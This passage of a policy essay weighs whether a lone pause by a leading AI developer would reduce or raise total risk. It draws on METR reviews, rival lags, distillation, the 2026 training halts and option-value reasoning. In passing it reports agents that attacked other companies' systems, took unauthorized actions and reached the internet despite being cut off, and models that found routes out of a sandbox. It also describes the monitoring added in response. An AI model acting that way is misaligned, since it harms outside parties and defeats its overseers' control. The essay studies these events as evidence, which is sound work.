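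The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of progress is one of the tests for a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's policy, and only such models can trigger the policy's duties to delay. Leaving the doubt out of the public version was convenient for the company. The omission doesn't prove a motive, since people often drop caveats when they shorten a document, and the public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate. But the lawsuit experiments would lead us to expect this kind of error, in which someone weighs the evidence honestly and still reaches the convenient conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy together and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

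METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before without rejecting its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not show it. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later tests and because there was no public sign that the model had automated research in a key field.

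### What Anthropic kept back

METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk, so readers cannot reproduce METR's reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes an analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

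The terms had been stricter for a smaller review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their work or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and their conclusions did not change. But when a company has a veto, the public may see only the reviews it finds acceptable, so a favourable review is weaker evidence. The November terms are better in this respect because a reader at least knows that something is missing.

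Because of the redactions, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that the company could show the committee the material in confidence without making it public, and asked for a copy by December 11.

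Anthropic's reason for the redactions could be both sincere and convenient. Publishing the details might well help less careful developers, and it would certainly help competitors. Byrne's request partly separates these motives, since sharing the report in confidence would give rivals little unless it leaked. If Anthropic refused that too, it would need to explain why it thought a leak was likely, or give another reason.

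The same reason also bears on whether a lone pause would backfire. If learning Anthropic's methods would noticeably speed up rivals, they would have less to learn once Anthropic stopped developing new ones, as pause advocates say. Anthropic could answer that rivals would lose little because it keeps its most valuable methods secret, but it would then need evidence that those secrets stay inside the company.

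METR's finding helps with only part of the board's problem. It shows how fast one developer is moving, which affects how dangerous that developer's work is and how long its lead might last. It does not show how rivals would react if that developer stopped.

### The charge that the pacing proposals serve Anthropic

Critics have also questioned the motives behind Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. The company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the proposals in September, and it already did much of the testing it wanted the government to require of everyone. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share listing.

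Karpf is equally doubtful about putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees beside them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who complains that METR lacks independence and staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

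The November assessment supports some of this criticism. Two and a half full-time staff is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the team could publish. But METR said publicly that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, so they were not just confirming their own view. METR also has a stake, since concern about AI helps it raise money. According to METR's *Updates*, it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

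Amodei answers the general charge by pointing to Anthropic's record. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes does not. Some of the proposals Amodei made in November would also be costly for Anthropic. They would leave AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the new safety law, and would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to ask for either.

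Leaders of two of Anthropic's rivals have supported ideas in the September plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea of embedded evaluators great and said OpenAI would adopt it too, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, agreed that AI development should slow down. Their support weakens the claim that the plan benefits only Anthropic, though praising a proposal is much easier than obeying a limit on the pace of development.

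Even if Karpf is right about who benefits, a rule that keeps Anthropic ahead could lower total risk. The proposals are also weak evidence of whether the company believes its own claim that pausing alone would backfire. A leading company that cared only about profit would ask everyone to slow down and decline to stop alone, but so would one that sincerely feared less careful rivals. If there were clear evidence that its closest rivals were just as careful, or too far behind to catch up during a pause, the sincere company would lose its reason to continue, while the profit-seeking company would look for another reason.

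## Gathering evidence on how rivals respond to restraint

Opinions alone will not change the view of A's board much, but some better evidence exists. Governments and research groups measure how far followers trail the leaders, reporters have documented how Chinese developers learn from American models, and several developers have already held something back while their rivals carried on. All of this bears on the size of the replacement and imitation effects.

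### How far behind the followers are

The replacement effect depends on how soon a rival could take the lead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results put the gap at about two months.

The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or not, so the private result is probably a better guide to what the model can do. *How far behind are open models?* compares models that anyone can download with the best closed ones and finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks.

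The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. According to its *Open-weight models*, downloadable models have been four months behind on that index on average since January 2026, but in October they were six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills.

A rival would need longer than these lags to catch up. Gan's formula for a leading country that stops completely can roughly convert each lag into a catch-up time. The last column below keeps Gan's assumptions about the follower's own research and rate of copying, and changes only the lag.

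| Comparison | Lag in months | Months to catch up if the leading country stops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, by DeepSeek's tests | 2 | 6 |
| Downloadable models, Epoch AI's index | 4 | 10 |
| Downloadable models, public benchmarks | 4–6 | 10–12 |
| Downloadable models, cyber skills | 6–7 | 12–13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, by CAISI's tests | 8 | 14 |
| Downloadable models, private benchmarks | 8–10 | 14–15 |

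Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the US could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A pause of a few weeks would use up little of even the shortest lead in the table, but a year-long pause might use up the whole lead, depending on which test is right.

But the table describes a halt by a whole country. If A is American and pauses alone, another American company would most likely take its place, and the leading ones are rarely more than a few months apart. Public tests can't measure that gap well, because companies don't release their strongest models right away. Days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it disclosed that it had a more powerful model.

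Law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that technological leads in AI don't last, so countries should not give up safety rules to gain one. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure is older than the tests in the table, and a gap in percentage points shrinks automatically as all systems approach the maximum score. The premise that leads are short-lived also supports the case against pausing, since a country could easily lose such a lead during a pause.

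The board also needs to know whether the rival that takes over is more dangerous. In July, the British and American government institutes tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It was much worse at hacking than the best American models. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to break into systems, whereas the testers needed the American models' safeguards switched off. This supports the assumption that some followers are less careful about misuse. It is little evidence on whether they are more likely to lose control of their systems, and no evidence about A's American rivals.

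### Where staff, customers and computing power would go

A pause by company A would be more likely to backfire if its people, customers and chips moved to less careful companies. Nobody has published good measurements of this, but events in 2026 show that staff can leave a company because it is going too fast or because it is going too slowly.

Several leaders of OpenAI's safety work left around the time of its summer pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought both companies were racing towards systems that people might not be able to control. A pause might therefore help A keep the staff it most needs for safety work, but drive away people who want to build the next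 model.

Differences in pay hint that most of A's departing researchers would probably stay in the United States. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

A lack of computing power may be the biggest obstacle to a follower replacing a developer that pauses. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that clever methods can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage. But the gap would shrink if the pausing developer gave up its rented data centres and a rival took them over. The developer can prevent this by keeping the chips and using them for safety research, at considerable expense.

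### How much followers learn from the leader

How much followers would slow once they ran out of things to copy depends on how much of their progress comes from copying.

One method of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation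 could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three are anonymous and may have a stake in the answer. Washington was restricting chip sales to China and had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. People close to those companies would naturally want credit for the companies' own work. The documents show that distillation is common but not what Chinese models would be like without it.

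Epoch AI's estimate falls between the two accounts. The organization thinks distillation may let a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power, though it calls the evidence patchy. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. On a difficult mathematics test, R1 scored 80%, one smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 73%, and another with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Distillation doesn't remove the need for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, so a follower still has to do much of the work itself.

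This disagreement matters because the catch-up time in Gan's formula depends heavily on how fast the follower copies. If copying were half as fast as Gan assumes, a follower six months behind would need between 16 and 17 months to catch up, instead of 12. With no copying, it would need about 31.

Followers also copy ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced their own within months, some using several times less computing power. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases, the first success also gave others a reason to spend money by showing that the goal was achievable, and rivals would no longer get that reassurance from a leader that stopped making discoveries.

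All this is evidence for an imitation effect, but a lone pause would produce only part of it. If A stops training but keeps selling its models, a follower eight months behind can still learn from everything A has already built. It can also switch to learning from B's models. Rich companies also copy poorer ones by reading their papers and studying their open models. The effect would be largest if A were well ahead of everyone else and paused long enough for followers to learn all they could from what it had already published and released.

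Withholding a finished model has a similar effect on followers and lets A keep more of its lead. Epoch AI notes that companies could make distillation much harder by keeping their most powerful models private or offering them only to selected customers. Pause advocates who rely on the copying argument therefore have to explain why A should stop training instead of just restricting release. They could answer that a dangerous model can escape before anyone releases it, but that argument is about A's own risk.

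### Whether rivals copy safety practices

Researchers can use dated records to test Amodei's recruitment story. If job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, companies competing for the same people should adopt the practice soon afterwards, and before companies that don't compete for them. He says the effect also works through customers and the media, and is weaker when the company setting the example is not the leader.

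The best-documented practice is publishing a policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

| Company | Published its first policy | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta and xAI | February 2025 | 17 |

The order fits Amodei's account, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind were Anthropic's closest competitors for researchers. But governments were also pushing companies to publish safety policies. The British government asked leading companies to do so before its AI safety summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish theirs before a third summit, in France in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its policy days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs just before or during the French one. Political deadlines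 explain the later dates, and perhaps some of the earlier ones, better than recruitment does.

OpenAI's policy also included a demanding commitment to pause development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk until the company had worked out better safeguards (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it held back work on the model. If OpenAI made this commitment because Anthropic had made a similar one three months earlier, then Anthropic's example helped to slow a rival almost three years later, and six months after Anthropic dropped its own promise. This is probably the best evidence that an example can produce more than easy imitation. But OpenAI had announced a team to prepare for catastrophic risks before its policy appeared, so it might have promised something similar anyway.

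Companies may also copy the exceptions in one another's safety policies. Anthropic broadened its exception for reckless rivals in October 2024. Google DeepMind published its own provisions about rivals in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. All three face the same competition, so they may have reached the idea separately. Still, anyone who counts the spread of safety policies as evidence for Amodei's account should count the spread of these exceptions as evidence against it.

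Embedded evaluators offer a better test because the start of the practice is well documented. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to work with them and has since begun, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Researchers can check which companies let evaluators in, how soon, and how much access they give. The accord makes it harder to tell who influenced whom, but if only the companies that compete with Anthropic for staff adopt the practice, that would support Amodei's view.

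### What happened after earlier acts of restraint

Genetic engineering has had a lone pause as well as its better-known collective one. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Other scientists worried that the bacterium might spread, and Berg postponed that step. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues spliced different genes into the same species of bacterium with a simpler technique that others could easily adopt. Berg's restraint had prevented one dangerous experiment but had not held back the field.

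In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The letter came from scientists who had taken the lead in the work, and it had the support of the US National Academy of Sciences. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium, which lasted until a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced it with safety precautions graded by risk in February 1975. The field was small, public money paid for most of the research, and there was no large industry with revenue to lose. So the moratorium is good evidence that leading scientists can start a collective pause, but weak evidence about how commercial rivals would respond to a company that stops alone.

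OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, an early language model, led two people to publish a copy and another to withhold his. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full one in November. In August two recent computer science graduates published their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, had also planned to release a copy but decided against it after discussing it with OpenAI and others. OpenAI had by then published enough about its method for others to follow, so a company that also kept its methods secret might have delayed copies for longer.

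Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap to publicly available systems had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment and competing products. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed that rush by some months, but it did not lead OpenAI to wait. OpenAI may not have known about the decision, in which case it could not have imitated it. The case is therefore better evidence on whether rivals take the place of a developer that holds back than on whether they follow its example.

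Governments can also restrict one company but not its rivals. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for four weeks but continued training its models. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compares programmers in Italy with others in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people there used tools to get round the block. Customers who could get round it had little need to switch to a rival, so the episode may understate how many would switch if a company withdrew a product everywhere.

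### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for almost two decades. It gave the model to selected organisations and withheld it from the public. Anthropic paused only the release and continued its own research.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows roughly how long the restriction could keep such abilities out of general use. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). By July 23, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, UK AISI and CAISI report. The most reliable succeeded in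 seven out of ten attempts. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was about to become freely downloadable, succeeded in one out of ten.

So less than 16 weeks after the announcement, anyone could use a model that had passed this test. Defenders had limited time to repair the flaws that Mythos found. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and its designers had built in a way through. A model that passes the test once may also be far less capable than Mythos in other respects.

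Rivals adopted at least the form of Anthropic's restraint. By August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, or it may have done what any company would do once its own models became good at hacking. The announcement also made the Trump administration much more interested in supervising releases, which gave companies another reason to be careful.

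Nobody knows what rivals would have done if Anthropic had released the model at once. They might have reached the same level sooner by distilling it. But every competitor learned from the announcement that such a model was possible. A board can't use this case to decide whether the restriction slowed rivals down or sped them up.

### OpenAI's two halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, and Anthropic seemed to follow its lead the first time. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. "We believe the entire field will have to coordinate on shared safety standards," Altman wrote, "but will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)). Four days earlier Anthropic had said it did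 not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

The order of events is different from the order of the announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI discovers its agents attacking Hugging Face and shuts them down |
| Late July | OpenAI begins its two-week pause, and Anthropic discloses incidents of its own |
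| August 7 | OpenAI finds that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities |
| August 14 | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces its pause |
| About September 1 | Anthropic announces that it had paused some training after its July incidents |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). That pause may have started before OpenAI told anyone about its own. If so, Anthropic at most copied OpenAI's decision to disclose its pause. Both companies had just found their agents breaking into other people's systems, so each had its own reason to stop.

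In the same weeks, both companies also endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and were preparing to sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes an AI commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter. Nolan suggests that the companies were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave. If so, imitation was more attractive than usual because investors and customers were watching, and it might be less attractive at another time.

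The two companies also introduced similar safeguards. OpenAI began alerting its safety staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and pausing the activity if they couldn't explain it. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a human. Both companies arranged for METR to review their incidents, and OpenAI did so first. Anthropic may have copied the choice of reviewer, but it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work in April, long before OpenAI's announcement.

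OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause came at great cost and delayed research, and puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly a fifth of what the monitored work uses. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause, and people in the industry called the model a big step forward. The two-week halt evidently did not stop the company from competing, but it also gave rivals little time to exploit its absence, so it is a poor test of the replacement effect.

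The second halt had a clearer cause. An agent under test at OpenAI managed to send queries to a public chatbot although it was not supposed to have internet access. The company again stopped training its most advanced models and this time also stopped all internal use of them. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the incident to September 20, while KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives September 2. Training resumed on October 1, so if Kahn's date is right, the halt lasted at most 11 days.

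This incident involved only OpenAI, so if a rival had stopped in the following days, that would have been better evidence of imitation than Anthropic's summer pause. But rivals knew that OpenAI would end its halt once it had closed one security gap. They had little reason to reorganise their own work in response to a halt that might last only a week or two.

The halt let OpenAI reduce the risk from its own work, but not eliminate it. The company moved frontier training into an environment with no internet access and had its strongest models search for ways out. The models found some, including previously unknown routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research still found several new vulnerabilities, which they reported three weeks after training resumed.

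### Experiments on races

In laboratory games, researchers can decide who pauses and when, which they can't do in real cases. In the AI race game described earlier, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A leader that lost its place by pausing might therefore be tempted to cut corners, but the followers, now less far behind, might take fewer risks.

Economists have also studied how people respond to a good example. In an experiment by Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (*Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, 2001), 44 students chose how much they would give to a shared fund for each average amount the others might give. Giving benefited the group but left the giver with less money. About half gave more when the others gave more, and almost a third gave nothing whatever the others did. If AI companies were similar, A's example could influence some of its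 rivals, but the main worry would be the rivals that ignored it.

Companies differ from students, though, because they have shareholders, can hire each other's staff, and have much more at stake. Games are useful for finding out which features of a race make imitation more likely, such as whether players can see each other's precautions, but the board can't use them to predict what B will do.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

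All the real cases leave out what rivals would have done otherwise. Suppose that B's pace of training is 100 before A pauses and 90 afterwards. It looks as if B followed A's example. But the change we observe is the effect of the pause plus the effect of everything else:

−10 = effect of the pause + effect of everything else.

If a security scare alone would have cut B's pace by 15, the pause made B go 5 faster than it otherwise would have. If the scare alone would have cut it by only 5, the pause slowed B by another 5. The same observation fits the replacement effect in the first case and the imitation effect in the second. The figures are invented, but the summer of 2026 presented the same problem, because a scare affected every leading company at once.

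Developers also choose when to pause, and they are more likely to do it right after an accident, when a model is nearly finished, or when rivals are too far behind to benefit. If past pauses did no harm, that may only be because companies didn't pause when it would have been harmful.

The measurements are too coarse to show the effect of a short halt. In Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag corresponds to 8 points, so two weeks corresponds to about 1 point. Yet estimates of how far DeepSeek trailed the frontier in spring 2026 differed by six months.

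A longer pause could have quite different effects from a two-week one. A competitor can't build a data centre or win over many large customers in two weeks, but it can do both in a year. Followers have enough of A's existing work to copy for two weeks, but might run short after a year. Replacement and imitation could both grow with the length of the pause, and nobody knows which would grow faster. Even if ten two-week pauses did no harm or inspired no one, that would not show that a one-year pause would have the same result.

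### What would change the board's mind

The board can decide in advance what it would make of each possible finding.

| Question | Favours the help claim | Favours the backfire claim | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do close rivals change their pace when A stops for reasons of its own? | They slow down or stop too | They speed up or bring releases forward | They change no more than usual |
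| How would followers fare without A's new outputs and ideas? | They would progress much more slowly | They would progress almost as fast | They would learn as much from B |
| Who would take the lead? | A company at least as careful as A | A less careful company | Nobody, because the pause is too short |
| Where do A's staff, customers and chips go? | They mostly stay with A | They go to less careful rivals | They go to equally careful rivals |
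| Who adopts a costly safety practice after A does? | Companies that compete with A for staff, before others do | Nobody, and rivals use A's delay to win customers | Everyone at once, after a new law or a shared accident |

In the first row, where rivals don't react at all, a pause still helps if each developer could cause a separate catastrophe, but it backfires in the example where one system is decisive. Evidence about rivals cannot show which case applies.

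One of several studies that could start now would measure how many customers switch to another company's models when a developer's service fails for a few hours, and which company they choose. Services that pass requests on to many developers' models already have the data. Failures happen at more or less random times, so unlike pauses, they don't coincide with industry-wide scares. However, the results would show only how customers react to a very short absence.

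A laboratory could test the dispute about distillation directly by training two models with the same computing power, giving only one of them access to a leading model's outputs, and measuring how much more computing power the other needed to match it. The difference should be large across many skills if the US official is right, and smaller if the people close to Chinese developers are. The laboratory should use private tests, because distillation might improve scores on public benchmarks more than it improves real ability.

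Researchers could list every safety practice the leading companies have announced since 2023, with dates, including those that no one copied. The uncopied practices matter because Amodei's examples come from memory, and people remember successes. Researchers could also use records of job moves to identify which companies compete most directly for the same staff. If recruitment drives imitation, those companies should adopt each other's practices sooner than others do, even when no government has asked them to.

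Anthropic could run the most useful experiment, using the wait it already imposes on research with each new frontier model. It could randomly set each wait at 14 or 28 days, then compare what rivals do. Random assignment would keep the length of a wait from depending on whatever else was happening at the time. Announcing only a random subset of the longer waits would help separate the effect of setting an example from the other effects of pausing, because a rival can't follow an example it hasn't heard about. Even 28 days is short, and a single company trains too few frontier models to get an answer quickly, but several companies could pool their results.

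Both sides should record their predictions before the next pause, whoever makes it. Otherwise, each side could claim afterwards that it had expected whatever the rival did. Suppose those who expect a backfire give a 60% chance that a close rival will bring forward a major release within 60 days, and those who expect a pause to help give it 20%. If the rival does so, the odds of a backfire triple, and a board that began at even odds becomes 75% confident that the pause backfired. That is above the two-thirds it needs to justify continuing next time. If the rival doesn't, the board's confidence falls to 33%. These figures are invented, and one release date would rarely be so informative, since companies change their schedules for many reasons.

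## Reaching a decision while doubt remains

Suppose A's board has heard all the evidence it can get quickly and still thinks a pause is as likely to backfire as to help. It can decide now or look for more evidence first. Looking is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision and the harm from waiting is no greater than the benefit of having the evidence.

### What more information is worth

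In the example where one system is decisive, total risk is 0.140 if A continues. If A pauses, total risk rises to 0.144 if rivals fill the gap and falls to 0.132 if they become more careful. If these two responses are equally likely, pausing now lowers expected risk by 0.002, to 0.138 (0.5 × 0.144 + 0.5 × 0.132).

If the board could first find out for certain how rivals would respond, it would continue in the bad case and pause in the good one. Expected risk would then be

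0.5 × 0.140 + 0.5 × 0.132 = 0.136,

a reduction of 0.004. Certainty is therefore worth 0.002 more than pausing at once.

A report from the outside analyst, who predicts backfire in 90% of the cases where it is true and 20% of those where it is false, is worth less. At even odds the analyst predicts backfire 55% of the time, and the board then continues. The other 45% of the time the board pauses, wrongly in 5 cases out of 45, at an average risk of

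(0.05 × 0.144 + 0.40 × 0.132) / 0.45 = 0.1333.

Overall expected risk is 0.55 × 0.140 + 0.45 × 0.1333 = 0.137, a reduction of 0.003.

The finance chief's report would move the board's probability of backfire to either 56% or 25%, both below the two-thirds it needs to continue. The board would pause either way, so the report would leave expected risk unchanged at 0.138.

Waiting also has a downside. Suppose A keeps training while it waits, and each month of delay adds 0.0004 to expected risk because any pause would start later.

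| Invented figures | Gain over pausing now | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Finance chief's report | 0 | None |
| Analyst's report | 0.001 | 2.5 months |
| Certain knowledge | 0.002 | 5 months |

The economist Ben Bernanke worked out a similar rule for companies in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). Under his rule, a company should make an investment it cannot undo only when waiting would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain.

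Information is worth most to a board that is close to changing its mind. If A's board starts at 10% instead of 50%, certainty is worth only 0.0004 more than pausing now, because the board would almost always have paused anyway. At two-thirds, certainty is worth about 0.0027. Even the finance chief's report has some value if the board starts between about 61% and 86%. At 70% the board would continue, but it would pause if the finance chief predicted that a pause would help. There is a 16% chance of that, which makes the report worth about 0.0004. A board that has nearly decided to continue should therefore still ask its managers, and take notice if they argue against their own interest.

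### Option value and what A can take back

The board also has to choose what A does while it learns. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) began the study of decisions in which one step is permanent and more information is coming. In such decisions, a reversible step is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, because the decision-maker can still change course. Economists call this extra worth *option value*, or *quasi-option value*.

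The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains this with a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. Preserving the forest is equally likely to be worth 320 or 60, and the government will learn which if it waits. Clearing it then would be worth 140. A promise now to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting and then choosing is worth 230 on average, because the government can still clear the forest if preserving it turns out to be worth only 60. Clearing the forest immediately would make it impossible to preserve it later.

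Every step open to A, including a pause, has some effects that A may not be able to undo, so a pause is not the reversible step in the way that leaving the forest alone is.

| Step | What A can undo | What A may not be able to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | It can restart training | Its rivals may keep the ground they gained |
| Training a more capable model | It can lock the model away or delete it | The model may already have escaped, or a thief may have copied it |
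| Selling access through its own servers | It can withdraw access | Rivals keep what they learned from the model's answers |
| Letting anyone download the model | It can stop distributing the model | Other people keep their copies |

Environmental economists have studied a similar conflict. According to *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, the unrecoverable cost of a policy is a reason to act later or do less, while irreversible damage from pollution is a reason to act sooner. Option value therefore favours whichever course, pausing or continuing to train, leaves more choices open later. For A, that depends mainly on how much of its lead it could win back after a pause.

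Let k be the share of the lost ground that A regains if it pauses, finds rivals filling the gap and resumes. If the board is sure to learn the answer, the expected risk of pausing first is

0.5 × (0.144 − 0.004k) + 0.5 × 0.132 = 0.138 − 0.002k.

Now suppose that A continues while the board learns, and pauses later if the news favours it. Let j be the share of the pause's benefit that A can still get by then. The expected risk of continuing first is

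0.5 × 0.140 + 0.5 × (0.140 − 0.008j) = 0.140 − 0.004j.

Continuing first is better only if j is greater than (1 + k)/2. For example, if A could regain half of the lost ground (k = 0.5), a late pause would have to keep more than three-quarters of its benefit (j > 0.75). The option to resume is worth at most 0.002 here, the same as certain knowledge. This agrees with *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989), which shows that when the choice is all or nothing, option value cannot exceed the value of information.

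The calculation assumes that the board learns equally well whichever course A takes. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes independent learning, which does not require the irreversible step, from dependent learning, which does. Biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. The case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing a site.

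The board can learn about B's safeguards without pausing, but it may not find out how B would respond to a pause until A stops. That is a reason to pause for a while. However, A can learn how its next model behaves only by continuing. Dependent learning therefore supports a small step in each direction, and the board should ask which uncertainty matters more to its decision. In the running example, the uncertainty about rivals matters more.

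### Four designs for a limited pause

A does not have to choose between a long pause and none. It could limit its commitment in several ways.

| Design | What stops | What ends it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial | Training | A fixed date | Rivals may not have time to react |
| Pause with a lapse clause | Training | Rivals fail to follow, or speed up | A has to judge what rivals are doing |
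| Pause after failed safety tests | Work on the dangerous model and similar ones | The model passes stricter tests | The tests may come too late or miss the danger |
| Slower release | Public access | Defenders are ready | The model still exists inside A |

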